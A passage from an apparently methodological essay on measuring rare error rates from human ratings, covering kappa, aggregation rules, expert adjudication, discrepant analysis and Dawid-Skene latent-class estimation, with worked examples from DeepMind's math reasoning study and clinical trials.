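We can also calculate agreement on flags for each DeepMind model by dividing the rate at which both raters flagged a solution by their average flag rate. Agreement is between 38% and 47% for four models, and between 0% and 14% for the five models with trace error rates below 5%, which include those Uesato and colleagues recommend. The figures for these five models are very uncertain because each depends on about one shared flag or none. In the row that reads 3.5 (0.5–6.5), a second shared flag among the 13 suspect solutions would have raised agreement from 14% to 27%. Papers should therefore print the four counts along with the percentages.

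### Kappa from a balanced sample

Researchers often check their raters on a sample with as many errors as non-errors, because a random sample would contain too few errors. The kappa from that sample doesn't apply to the data they go on to measure, where errors are rarer. In an example from *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, two examiners gave the same yes/no rating to 53 of 60 eyes, but both said yes for 52 of those, and kappa was 0.18. If the 53 matching ratings were instead 27 shared yeses and 26 shared noes, with the same seven disagreements, kappa would be 0.77.

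Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem on a much larger scale in *Why LLMs Give In*, which studied how often language models give up a correct medical answer when a user makes a false claim. A language model judged 1.2 million trials, and by its verdicts the models gave in 4.65% of the time. To check the judge, a researcher and a physician labelled about 480 responses and resolved their disagreements. The judge had decided that the model gave in in half of these responses. Kappa between the judge and the human labels was 0.866.

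With the judge's verdicts split evenly, chance agreement is 50%, so this kappa means that the humans and the judge agreed on 93.3% of the responses and disagreed on about 32. What that implies for the full data depends on where the 32 fell:

| Where the disagreements fell | Kappa in the full data | Rate by human labels |
|---|---|---|
| All among responses the judge had flagged | above 0.9 | 4% |
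| Evenly in both halves | about 0.5 | 11% |
| All among responses the judge had not flagged | below 0.4 | 17% |

These projections are rough because the checked responses came from only ten medical questions. Still, a kappa of 0.866 could come from a judge that gets the rate about right or from one that misses nearly three quarters of the cases. The disagreement rate in each half would have been much more informative.

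### Agreement without accuracy

These measures show how closely raters agree, not whether they are correct, as *Concordance Analysis* (2011) explains in its introduction to the method for doctors. Suppose 10 of 200 solutions contain an error, and both raters catch the same four and miss the same six. Agreement is 100% and every coefficient equals 1, but the measured error rate is 2% and the true rate is 5%.

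DeepMind's raters could easily have missed the same errors. Both saw the same reference solution, so both might have missed a faulty line that resembled it. The screening test they had all passed probably contained few subtle cases, because the researchers had agreed on every solution in it.

Low agreement is ambiguous too. If one rater catches four of the ten errors and the other catches four different ones, they agree on no flags, even though every flag is correct and together they have found eight errors. Statistical models that estimate accuracy from patterns of agreement rely on assumptions about how raters' mistakes are related.

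If each item has a single right label, then whenever two raters disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. Their average share of mistaken judgements is therefore at least half the disagreement rate. For the model with 3.4% trace error, the raters disagreed on 6.8% of solutions, so on average they misjudged at least 3.4% of them, which is as large as the error rate they were measuring.

### What papers report

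Uesato and colleagues did better than most by reporting agreement at all. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 human annotation tasks from 1,603 papers at the main conferences on language processing. The papers reported no measure of agreement for 502 of 766 tasks (66%) in 2018–2021 and 1,103 of 1,901 (58%) in 2022–2025. These counts include tasks with a single annotator, which have no agreement to report. Papers that used people to evaluate a model's output were less likely to describe their quality control than papers that built a dataset.

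Most of the agreement measures reported in 2022–2025 were alpha or some form of kappa. Agreement measured by F1, which for a yes/no label is the same as agreement on flags, was reported for only 24 tasks.

Papers stated how they settled disputes even less often. In the same period, 75.6% of tasks had no stated procedure, which again includes tasks with one annotator per item. Papers reported a majority vote for 12.0%, discussion until the annotators agreed for 5.5%, a decision by an expert for 2.2% and an additional annotator for 1.4%. The extraction also has errors, as the language model matched the researchers' settled labels on this question about 80% of the time.

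The survey also includes a small example of the rare-category problem. For each of 71 tasks, two annotators recorded whether the paper gave the nation of origin of the task's own annotators, which papers seldom do. They agreed 88.7% of the time, with an alpha of −0.052. Kunilovskaya and colleagues attribute the negative value to the scarcity of positive cases and advise against reading it as substantive disagreement. But together the two figures imply that the annotators gave only eight "yes" labels in all and never both said "yes" to the same task.

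## Should an error count only when raters agree?

Counting an error only when raters agree removes most mistaken flags, but it also removes real errors that are hard to see. The resulting error rate can be more or less accurate than one rater's, depending on how many real errors each rater misses, which teams seldom know.

Teams deal with disagreement in several ways. They can count an item as an error only if every rater flags it, or if any rater does. With three or more raters, they can take a majority vote. They can also discard the disputed items and calculate the rate from the rest, or discard all ratings from raters who often disagree with the others. In DeepMind's table, at least one comparison changes direction depending on whether only the flags that raters share are counted or all flags are.

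### How each rule changes the rate

The formulas are simple if the raters' mistakes are *conditionally independent*. This means that, given the truth about an item, one rater's mistake gives no information about another's. Write p for the probability that a single rater flags an item, which is Se if the item contains an error and f if it doesn't. The probability that the item counts as an error is then

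both of two raters flag it: p²

at least one of two flags it: 1 − (1 − p)²

at least two of three flag it: 3p² − 2p³

Applying one of these formulas to Se and f gives the rule's sensitivity and false-positive rate, which go into the earlier formula for the observed rate. If two raters each have Se = 0.90 and f = 0.03, a rule that requires both to flag an item catches 81% of faulty items and wrongly flags 0.09% of clean ones. At a true error rate of 2%, the observed rate is 0.81 × 0.02 + 0.0009 × 0.98, or 1.7%.

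Discarding disputed items also shrinks the total:

observed error rate = (share both flag) / (share both flag + share neither flags)

The next table applies these rules at a true error rate of 2% and f = 0.03. Se is 0.90 for obvious errors and 0.40 for subtle ones.

| Rule | Observed rate, Se = 0.90 | Counted errors that are real | Observed rate, Se = 0.40 | Counted errors that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
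| One rater | 4.7% | 38% | 3.7% | 21% |
| Both of two raters | 1.7% | 95% | 0.4% | 78% |
| Either of two raters | 7.8% | 25% | 7.1% | 18% |
| Majority of three | 2.2% | 88% | 1.0% | 73% |
| Disputed items dropped | 1.8% | 95% | 0.4% | 78% |

When errors are obvious, three of the rules give rates close to 2%. Two raters seldom flag the same clean item by chance, so requiring a second flag removes nearly all the false flags and loses only a few real errors. When errors are subtle, requiring two flags lowers the sensitivity from 0.40 to 0.16, and the observed rate is a fifth of the true rate. Most of the counted errors are still real, so someone who spot-checks them will find few false flags and could easily overlook the undercount.

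Discarding disputed items gives almost the same result as requiring two flags. Only 6–7% of the items are disputed, so dropping them hardly changes the total, and the number that both raters flagged stays the same. In the subtle case, the raters dispute 48% of the real errors and both miss another 36%.

A majority vote is a compromise, and its result can depend heavily on who votes. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, point out that removing one rater can flip any item decided by a single vote, and that a few flips can reorder systems with similar scores. In the table's example, a third of the errors counted by majority were decided by a two-to-one vote when errors are obvious, compared with 86% when they are subtle.

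A team that doesn't know its raters' sensitivity (Se) can't safely use any of these rules. A shared-flag rate of 1.7% could come from a true rate of 2% and raters with Se = 0.90, or from a true rate of about 10% and raters with Se = 0.40.

### How a rule can favour one system

Sensitivity depends on the errors as well as the raters, so it can differ between two systems that the same people rate. Suppose system A makes obvious errors, which each rater catches 90% of the time, and system B makes subtle ones, which each rater catches 40% of the time. Both have a true error rate of 2%. If only shared flags count, the measured error rates are 1.7% for A and 0.4% for B, so B looks four times as reliable.

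B would look better than A even if it were a good deal worse. With a true error rate of 5%, B would score 0.9% on shared flags, about half of A's figure. Counting errors flagged by a majority of three raters would also put B slightly ahead, at 2.0% against A's 2.2%. Counting any flag would correctly rank A ahead, at 7.8% against B's 8.8%, but needless flags would make up most of both figures.

Training methods could plausibly differ in this way. A process-supervised reward model is trained on human labels, so it should be best at rejecting the kinds of mistakes that people notice, and the remaining mistakes would be harder for raters to see. Uesato and colleagues didn't measure sensitivity separately for each system, so the size of any such effect in their experiment is unknown.

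### When raters make the same mistakes

Independence is a generous assumption for people like DeepMind's raters, who all worked from the same instructions and reference solutions.

Suppose that on 30% of items, something about the item leads all the raters to the same verdict, and that they judge the rest independently. Each rater alone still has Se = 0.90 and f = 0.03. Two raters now both wrongly flag 0.96% of clean items, about ten times as many as before. The share of all items that both flag rises from 1.7% to 2.6%, and only 64% of those are real errors, down from 95%. Counting items flagged by a majority of three raters gives 3.0%. Counting items flagged by either of two raters gives 6.9%, less than before, because the second rater adds fewer new flags. If the raters always agreed, every rule would give the single rater's 4.7%.

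Adding raters therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent. A third rater who misunderstands the instructions in the same way as the first two will mostly agree with their mistakes.

### What disappears with the disputed items

If a team drops a share D of its items, then

true error rate = (1 − D) × (true rate among kept items) + D × (true rate among dropped items)

Suppose a study drops the 10% of items on which raters disagree, and the true error rate among the rest is 2%. The overall rate is 1.8% if none of the dropped items contain an error and 11.8% if all of them do. Dropping the disputed items is harmless only if they contain errors about as often as the others, and there is good evidence that they contain errors more often.

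The closest evidence to the DeepMind case comes from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 3,400 mathematical solutions for testing whether AI systems can find wrong steps. Three experts with doctoral-level training looked for the first error in each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined. The team discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three experts gave the same answer. Among the GSM8K solutions it kept, the first three experts had agreed on 95.9% of the correct ones but on only 66.7% of the faulty ones.

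Keeping only the solutions on which the experts agreed immediately would therefore have removed a third of the faulty ones and 4% of the correct ones. In *ProcessBench*, 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with a right final answer contain an error. If the stricter rule had removed the same shares from this group, the error rate would have fallen to about 2.5%. This projection is rough. Nearly all the faulty GSM8K solutions had a wrong final answer, which probably made their errors easier to see, but the experts also had to agree on *which* step was wrong, and a yes-or-no judgment would have produced fewer disputes. The 3.5% already excludes solutions on which no three experts agreed.

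Discarding is common in this kind of work. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of errors in scientific and logical reasoning, also used three annotators per solution and reports an overall discard rate of about 15%.

Some teams check whether dropping disputed questions changes their dataset. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) asked two experts in social psychology to rate how much responsibility or blame a character in a story deserved, as "no", "low", "medium" or "high". The experts disagreed on 1,161 of 8,800 questions. The team dropped those questions because it wanted one reference answer per question without forcing the experts to agree. The share of questions based on real-life stories fell only from 39.3% to 37.5%, and the proportions for features such as whether the character had acted intentionally shifted by at most 2.4 percentage points.

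The filter kept the range of topics but changed the mix of answers. Among the blame questions on invented scenarios, it removed 25% of those labelled "medium" but only 3% of those labelled "no" and 5% of those labelled "high". (The counts before filtering give each disputed question one label, although the experts had given it two.) Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't recover the excluded disagreements.

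Comparing topics before and after dropping disputed items will catch some distortions. In *When LLMs Disagree*, Ingram, Banerjee and Fox (2025) used two language models to classify research abstracts as relevant or irrelevant to a development goal. When the models disagreed, a simple classifier could often tell from the vocabulary which model had labeled an abstract relevant. Dropping those abstracts would change the mix of topics, and the comparison should show it.

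In other data, disputed items look much like the rest. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) tried to use features such as the length and wording of the text to predict which judgements doctors would dispute. Their best model using these features scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Filtering out disputed items could remove many hard cases from a dataset like this without visibly changing its composition.

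### Agreeing on the standard but not on the case

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical chatbots, has a consensus subset in which the *criteria* for judging answers are selected by physician agreement. *RubricsTree* (2026), which used the subset to train a model, says the subset keeps only behaviours on which a panel of physicians strongly agreed, such as referring emergencies, and describes these criteria as deterministic and unambiguous.

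Physicians still disagreed often when they applied the consensus criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 34 of these criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, and on 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. Physicians evidently agree more readily that a chatbot should refer emergencies than on whether a particular answer did so properly.

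Dropping the disputed cases as well would remove some kinds of cases more than others. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the patient's question lacked information or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% of cases without such uncertainty. A chatbot that gives confident advice without asking for missing details would fail mostly on the unclear questions, and dropping disputed cases would remove about twice as large a share of those as of the clear ones.

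A test set made up mostly of items on which raters agree can overstate how well systems detect offensive language. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) collected five judgements on each of 10,753 tweets and trained a classifier to detect offensive ones. Its F1 was 0.860 on tweets with a unanimous label and 0.574 on tweets with a three-to-two split. They then collected new judgements on part of the test set from a 2020 competition, and three quarters of those tweets got a unanimous label. The 81 submissions they examined averaged 0.915 on these and 0.656 on the three-to-two splits.

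Part of the drop must come from the labels, because a three-to-two majority will sometimes be wrong, and a system will then lose points for a correct answer. But the split labels still carried some information. When Leonardelli and colleagues trained a classifier only on tweets with split votes, it reached an F1 of 0.639, which fell to 0.505 when they replaced the majority labels with random ones.

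### Dropping raters

Filtering can also remove raters, as DeepMind did with the training data for its process-supervised reward model. The team had a fifth of the training problems rated by two people each, and discarded all ratings from anyone whose agreement with others on those problems was below 75%. This removed four of the 21 raters and 21% of the labelled data, leaving 530 of 675 problems.

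Uesato and colleagues had good reasons for doing so. They read the disagreements and found that the four were usually the ones in error. Most raters also had either clearly high or clearly low agreement, so the exact cut-off mattered little. Without such a check, a cut-off can remove a rater whose agreement is low because they are more careful than the others. Suppose half the items are faulty and all three raters have f = 0.03, but two of them catch 40% of the errors and the third catches 90%. The two careless raters agree with each other on 73% of items, and the careful one agrees with each of them on 68%. A cut-off at 70% average agreement would remove only the careful rater.

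When errors are rare, the danger is instead that ranking raters by agreement can give first place to someone who never flags anything. At a true error rate of 2%, two raters with Se = 0.90 and f = 0.03 agree with each other on 93.9% of items, but each would agree with a rater who never flags anything on 95.3%.

It is better to judge raters on items with known answers. Leonardelli and colleagues put one such tweet in every batch of five and removed workers who got fewer than 70% of these right. Three linguists had agreed on each of these test tweets, so the test could detect inattention but revealed little about skill with difficult tweets. Even after this screening, workers split three to two on 28% of the tweets.

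Removing raters does little to reduce disagreement that comes mainly from the items. In the HealthBench data, Borgohain and Mariathas identified seven physicians with unusual grading patterns. Deleting their votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

### When filtering is worth it

Filtering is easiest to defend when the goal is a reliable answer key. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) generated pairs of conversations between customers and AI agents, instructing one agent in each pair to behave better than the other. Two language models then compared the conversations, and the method kept a pair only if both models preferred the intended conversation. In a sample of 150 pairs, the majority of three human annotators agreed with the intended label 73.3% of the time before filtering and 84.6% afterwards. The annotators' confidence hardly rose, so the remaining pairs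 were apparently not much easier to judge.

Going by these percentages, the humans agreed with the labels on 22 of the 46 pairs the filter removed. A team building a test can accept that loss because it can generate more pairs. But a team estimating how often a system fails can't replace discarded items without changing what it measures.

Strict rules help in measuring rare errors because they lower the floor that needless flags set for the measured rate. If the true rate falls from 2% to 1% and Se = 0.90, the shared-flag rate falls by 47%, from 1.7% to 0.9%, while a single rater's flag rate falls by only 18%. This is a strong argument for requiring agreement when tracking one kind of error in one kind of system, provided that the raters work independently and the errors don't become subtler as they become rarer.

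A team can apply them all to the same ratings instead of choosing a single rule. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) did this to measure how often experts and crowd workers preferred opposite responses, using 10,461 comparisons between AI responses, each judged by two experts and two crowd workers. The experts disagreed with each other on half the items, so the result depended on how to treat split votes. Keeping only items on which each group was unanimous left 27.6% of the data and gave a rate of 9.2%. Four ways of settling the splits on the full data gave rates between 2.5% and 29.8%.

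For rare errors, the shared-flag, single-rater and any-flag rates are more informative together than any one of them alone. In the earlier example, a shared-flag rate of 1.7% could come from a true rate of 2% or of 10%, and a reader who sees only the 1.7% can't tell which. With a true rate of 2%, the single-rater rate would be 4.7% and the any-flag rate 7.8%. With a true rate of 10%, they would be 6.7% and 11.7%.

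## Does expert adjudication settle the disputed cases?

A team can have an expert review disputed items instead of counting or dropping them by a fixed rule. This usually moves the measured error rate closer to the truth. But adjudication can't catch errors that all the original raters missed, and when errors are rare, the result can depend heavily on how strict the adjudicator is.

### Who settles a dispute

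The simplest adjudicator is a third rater with the same training as the first two. This gives the same result as a majority vote of three, but the third rater reads only the disputed items. A team can instead give the deciding vote to a senior expert, or ask the original raters to discuss each disputed item until they agree.

Clinical trials often use a panel of doctors who don't know which treatment each patient received. In *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials*, Wandel, Desai and colleagues (2024) analysed seven trials with such panels. Two experts reviewed each reported event separately, the panel discussed the events they disagreed on, and its chair broke ties.

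Discussion can reveal something one rater overlooked, but it can also let one confident person decide the verdict. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, point out that if the others follow a dominant member, the group amounts to a single, possibly poor, assessor. If every member records a verdict before the discussion, the team can at least see how much the discussion changed the result.

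Adjudicators shouldn't know which system produced an item or who gave which label, since they may defer to a colleague they respect. Yeadon and colleagues hid from their adjudicator whether a proposed label for a physics solution came from the physicists or from the AI models. Raters who discuss their own disputes face to face can't avoid knowing who gave which label.

A team can also test whether the adjudicator is blind to the system. *Added Value of a Blinded Outcome Adjudication Committee*, an analysis of a stroke trial, gives the criterion that an assessor guessing which of two treatments a patient received should not be right significantly more than half the time. The same test would work for two language models with recognisable styles.

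### The errors nobody disputed

Suppose two raters make independent mistakes, and a perfect expert settles their disputes but sees nothing else. The team then counts every real error that at least one rater flagged, plus the clean items that both raters flagged:

observed error rate = π·[1 − (1 − Se)²] + (1 − π)·f²

At a true error rate of 2% and f = 0.03, the observed rate is 2.1% if Se = 0.90, which is close to the true rate. If Se = 0.40, the observed rate is 1.4%, because both raters missed the same 36% of the errors and nobody looked at those items again.

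| Who rereads which items | Items reread per 1,000 | Observed rate, Se = 0.90 | Observed rate, Se = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third rater, disputed items | 61–67 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| A perfect expert, disputed items | 61–67 | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| A perfect expert, all flagged items | 71–78 | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| A perfect expert, all items | 1,000 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

An expert hardly improves on a third rater when errors are obvious. The expert helps more when errors are subtle, but even a perfect expert leaves the estimated rate about a third too low.

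Rereading the items that both raters flagged seems to make little difference in the table, but it matters if raters share mistakes. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 30% of the items have some feature that leads both raters to the same verdict. With Se = 0.90, the rate would be 2.9% if the expert saw only disputes, because the count would include the false flags that both raters share. It would fall to 1.9% if the expert read every flagged item.

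In medical testing, rechecking only conflicting results is called *discrepant analysis*, or discrepant resolution. Researchers compare a new test with an older, imperfect one, apply a third test wherever the two disagree, and use its results to correct the older test's. The US FDA advises against this and gives an example with 220 people. The new and old tests agree on 211 of them, but both are wrong about seven. A perfect third test is applied to the other nine and matches the new test in eight. Agreement between the new test and the "corrected" results rises from 95.9% to 99.5%, but the seven shared errors remain, so the corrected results show 46 people with the condition instead of the true 51.

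Rechecking only the disputed cases can turn disagreements into agreements but not the reverse, so even settling them by coin flip would raise the apparent agreement. In *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay*, a study of a test for pneumonia bacteria, measured sensitivity for one species rose from 91% to 100%, and specificity from 96% to 100%, after the researchers retested the samples with conflicting results.

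Tai, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, compared a new test for 22 respiratory infections with an established one and found 86 conflicting results. An independent laboratory, which didn't know the original results, retested those samples with a third test. The third test's results matched the new test's in 55 cases and the established one's in 31. Tai and colleagues reported these numbers but did not reclassify any results, because the third test was imperfect and they had used it only on samples with conflicting results.

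For rhinoviruses and enteroviruses, the new test detected 172 of the 188 infections that the established test had found among newly collected samples, or 91.5%. If Tai and colleagues had reclassified the disputed samples using the third test's results, the figure would have risen to 174 of 177, or 98.3%, without anyone retesting the 1,461 samples on which the first two tests agreed.

*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reports that methodologists typically advise against discrepant analysis because its estimates are biased. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) nevertheless defends it as preferable in some scenarios. Adjudication can likewise give a biased but useful estimate of an error rate, though it is a mistake to treat the adjudicated labels as the truth. For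 subtle errors, the adjudicated estimate of 1.4% is below the true rate of 2%, but it is closer than a single rater's 3.7% or the 0.4% from counting only shared flags.

### Looking for rare failures in old benchmarks

A team that has an answer key can recheck every apparent error, as Vendrow and colleagues did for 15 benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected any that at least one model appeared to get wrong. They removed badly written questions and corrected wrong answers in the key. Of 300 questions from GSM8K, they removed 26 and corrected the answer to one.

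After this cleaning, most of the models still failed some very easy questions. One such question was what got full of ink when someone stirred coffee with a pen. When asked which of two events came second, several models gave the first one more than 85% of the time.

Like adjudicating disputes, this procedure can miss errors on which everyone agrees. If every model gave the answer in the key, nobody inspected the question, even though that answer could be wrong. Vendrow and colleagues therefore call their count of faulty questions a lower bound. They had, however, inspected every apparent failure by the models they tested, so false alarms could hardly inflate those models' error rates. A newer model could still be marked wrong for disagreeing with the key on a faulty question that nobody had inspected.

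### Sampling the items that nobody flagged

The remedy for the blind spot is to send the expert a random sample of undisputed items too. The FDA recommends rechecking at least a subset of the agreed results, using the best available standard. Since raters who look for rare errors flag few items, the expert can read all the flagged ones and a sample of the rest. The estimate is then

estimated error rate = (E + k·U/m) / N

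Here N is the number of items, E is the number of errors the expert confirms among the flagged items, U is the number of unflagged items, m is the number of unflagged items in the sample the expert reads, and k is the number of those that contain an error. Each error found in the sample stands for U/m unflagged items. If the expert is always right and the sample is random, the estimate is correct on average.

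The estimate can still be far off in any one study. Suppose raters with a sensitivity of 0.40 review 1,000 items with a true error rate of 2%. They flag 71 items, 13 of which contain an error, and leave 929 unflagged, seven of which contain an error. If the expert reads 100 of the 929, each error found there counts as 9.3 errors and raises the estimated error rate by almost one percentage point.

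| Errors found among the 100 | Probability | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 1.3% |
| One | 38% | 2.2% |
| Two or more | 17% | 3.2% or higher |

A single item can therefore change the estimate from 1.3% to 2.2%. The expert would have to read about half of the unflagged items before each error found counted as only two errors in the estimate. Finding no errors in the sample also gives little reassurance, because that is the most likely result here even though the raters missed more than a third of the errors.

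The problem is worse with only 200 items. In the DeepMind row with 3.5 (0.5–6.5), raters flagged 13 solutions and left 187 unflagged. If an expert had read 50 of the 187, each error found would have added 1.9 percentage points to the estimate. With a sample this small, it would be better for the expert to read every solution.

Kahan and colleagues suggest another way to reduce missed errors. They studied trials in which local doctors report suspected events and a central expert reviews only those. If the local doctors miss 20% of events and the expert independently misses 5%, the procedure misses 24%. It makes little sense to trust the local doctors to rule events out but not to confirm them. Kahan and colleagues advise the local doctors to report every case unless it is definitely not an event.

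For AI outputs, this would mean telling raters to flag anything doubtful and having the expert remove the false flags. Suppose the raters with Se = 0.40 relax their criterion until they catch 70% of errors. If their ability to tell faulty items from clean ones (d′) stays the same, their false-positive rate rises from 3% to about 13%. An expert who read every flagged item would then estimate an error rate of 1.8% instead of 1.3%, but would have to read about 265 items per 1,000 instead of 71.

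Mixing the sampled, unflagged items into the expert's queue without marking them also makes the expert's judgement fairer. If the queue contained only disputed items, the expert would know that someone had objected to each one.

### Does adjudication change conclusions?

In medicine, adjudication often changes how many cases there are, but it seldom changes which treatment or system looks better.

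In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, on a five-point scale from none to most severe. They first worked alone, then discussed every image they disagreed on until they reached a consensus. Of the 1,813 images clear enough to grade, 210 showed at least moderate disease by the final grades. A majority vote of their initial grades had missed 25 of these (11.9%), while single specialists had missed between 18% and 26%.

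The discussion also moved ten images below the moderate grade, so the rate of moderate or worse disease rose only from 10.8% to 11.6%. The discussion had a larger effect on subtle cases, raising the rate of any disease, including mild disease, from 14.6% to 18.5%. Many of the mild cases depended on tiny spots that are easy to miss or to mistake for dust on the lens.

These figures probably understate what the specialists missed, because nobody revisited the images on which all three had agreed. The specialists also found the written definitions ambiguous in places and agreed on more precise ones as they went along, so some images may have changed grade because the standard had changed, not because someone had overlooked something.

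Krause and colleagues then used both sets of grades to compare versions of an AI system for detecting moderate or worse disease. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original version scored 0.952 against the majority grades and 0.942 against the adjudicated ones. The improved version scored 0.986 against both. It was better under either set of grades, but the measured improvement was about 30% larger with the adjudicated ones.

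The heart trials, which included 46,691 patients, show the same pattern on a larger scale. The committees confirmed between 62% and 88% of the hospitalisations for heart failure that local doctors had reported. Wandel and colleagues found that removing the unconfirmed events mostly didn't change the estimated benefits of the drugs. A committee that doesn't know who received which drug will tend to reject about the same share of events in each group, which lowers both rates but leaves their ratio roughly unchanged. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* also reports no substantial change in the estimated effects in a stroke trial with 4,881 patients.

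It is less clear that local assessors can be trusted when they know which treatment patients received. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* is a review of cancer trials in which they did know. Compared with central reviewers, local investigators slightly overestimated the treatment's effect on how long patients lived without their cancer getting worse, but did not overestimate how often tumours responded. Only about half of the reports that described both kinds of assessment gave results from both.

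This is encouraging for comparisons between AI systems, but the heart trials had between 164 and 1,128 confirmed hospitalisations each. With that many events, a few odd adjudication decisions make little difference, but they can determine the result when one system has seven suspected errors and another has eleven.

### One expert's threshold

When errors are rare, most disputed items are clean. If the true error rate is 2% and each rater catches 90% of errors (Se = 0.90) and wrongly flags 3% of clean items (f = 0.03), about 94% of disputed items are clean. A perfect expert rejects all of these false flags, which gives an estimated error rate of 2.1%. Upholding one in ten of them raises the estimate to 2.6%, and upholding half raises it to 4.9%. Excessive leniency distorts the estimate much less, since an expert who rejects all the false flags and half of the real disputed errors still gets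 1.9%.

The standard of evidence for confirming an event can also decide a close comparison. In PARAGON-HF, one of the seven heart trials, the drug's benefit was borderline by the committee's verdicts, but nominally positive both by the local doctors' reports and when experts reviewed the events under a less stringent standard. Nearly 92% of the committee's rejections were due to inadequate paperwork. Wandel and colleagues also found that patients whose hospitalisations the committees had rejected were about as likely to die later as those whose hospitalisations had been confirmed. Many of the rejected events were therefore probably real, or at least serious.

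The error rate in the physics study depended heavily on the lead author, who set the label for 16 of the 24 errors among solutions with a correct answer. If another adjudicator had accepted none of those 16 as errors, the rate would have been 5.2% instead of 15.6%. That is an extreme case, because some of the disputes may have been about which step was wrong rather than whether there was an error. The physicists and the AI models agreed 79.3% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but when both named a step, they named the same one only 51.4% of the time. The adjudication may also have left some errors out, since Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the correct answer could have made subtle errors easier to miss.

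A written rule can reduce the number of these decisions left to the adjudicator. In a pilot study, Yeadon and colleagues found that annotators disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, in which a model tries an approach and then abandons it. They decided to count false statements made along the way as errors, but not the abandonment itself. Without the eight errors that were in exploratory passages or later repaired, the rate would have been 10.4%. The rule doesn't establish which of the two rates is right, but it lets readers see what the team counted.

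DeepMind's team did not resolve its raters' disputes. The ten models had about 220 disputed solutions in total, few enough for one expert to read. The published ranges show how much the error rates would have depended on that expert's threshold for flagging a solution. In the row listed as 3.4 (0.0–6.8), the raters disagreed about every flagged solution, so the expert could have arrived at any rate in that range.

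Suppose the expert upheld the same share of disputed flags for every model. The table shows the results for four that used a reward model to choose among their solutions.

| Training and choice of solution | Trace error if the expert upholds 10% | If the expert upholds 50% | If the expert upholds 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot + final-answer RL, ORM | 4.2% | 12.5% | 18.7% |
| SFT + final-answer RL, ORM | 1.1% | 3.7% | 5.6% |
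| SFT, PRM | 1.1% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| SFT + ORM-RL, ORM | 0.7% | 3.4% | 5.4% |

The first model's error rate is more than three times the second's at every threshold, even though the rates themselves vary more than fourfold. The order of the last two models depends on the threshold, and the PRM model moves ahead once the expert upholds more than about 63% of disputed flags. An expert might also uphold a larger share of one model's disputed flags than another's, if more of them were right. A second expert could read the same 220 solutions without seeing the first one's verdicts, and the difference between their rates would show how much the choice of expert matters. Some disputes would remain even then, because the definition of an error allows both answers.

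## Can the true rate be estimated without an answer key?

If raters make their mistakes independently, a team can estimate the true error rate from their flags, without an expert or any items of known status. If the raters make the same mistakes, the estimate can be badly wrong, and the team may not be able to tell from the flags.

### Working backwards from the flags

The usual tool is a *latent-class model*, which treats each item's true status, faulty or clean, as hidden ("latent"). Fitting the model means finding the values of the true error rate π and each rater's sensitivity and false-positive rate that make the observed flags most probable.

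Suppose raters A and B flag an item and rater C doesn't. If the item contains an error, the probability of this pattern is Se for A, times Se for B, times 1 − Se for C. If the item is clean, the same product uses their false-positive rates. Since nobody knows which case applies, the model weights the two by how common they are:

P(A and B flag, C doesn't) = π·Se_A·Se_B·(1 − Se_C) + (1 − π)·f_A·f_B·(1 − f_C)

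Multiplying the raters' probabilities is valid only if their mistakes are conditionally independent. The product of these probabilities over all items is the *likelihood*, and the best estimates are the values that maximize it.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to find them when the true answers are missing. In one of their examples, five anaesthetists had rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. The method alternates between judging the items and judging the raters:

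1. Give each item a starting probability of containing an error, such as the share of raters who flagged it.
2. Treat these probabilities as fractions of an error, and calculate π and every rater's Se and f from them.
3. Use those values to recalculate each item's probability with Bayes' rule, which compares how well "faulty" and "clean" each explain its flags.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

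Here is one round for ten items and three raters.

| Item | Flagged by | Starting probability of an error | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | 100% | 99.9% |
| 2 | A and B | 67% | 97% |
| 3 | C | 33% | 6% |
| 4–10 | Nobody | 0% | 0.3% |

The starting probabilities add up to two errors in ten items, so the estimated error rate is π = 0.20. Rater A flagged items 1 and 2, whose probabilities add up to 1.67, so A's sensitivity is Se = 0.83. The remaining third of item 2 counts as a wrongly flagged clean item, out of eight clean items in total, which gives A a false-positive rate of f = 0.042. B gets the same values. C flagged items 1 and 3, and has a lower sensitivity (Se = 0.67) and a higher false-positive rate (f = 0.083).

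For item 2, the "faulty" explanation then has a weight of 0.20 × 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.33 = 0.0463, and the "clean" one has a weight of 0.80 × 0.042 × 0.042 × 0.917 = 0.0013. The new probability of an error is 0.0463 / (0.0463 + 0.0013), or 97%.

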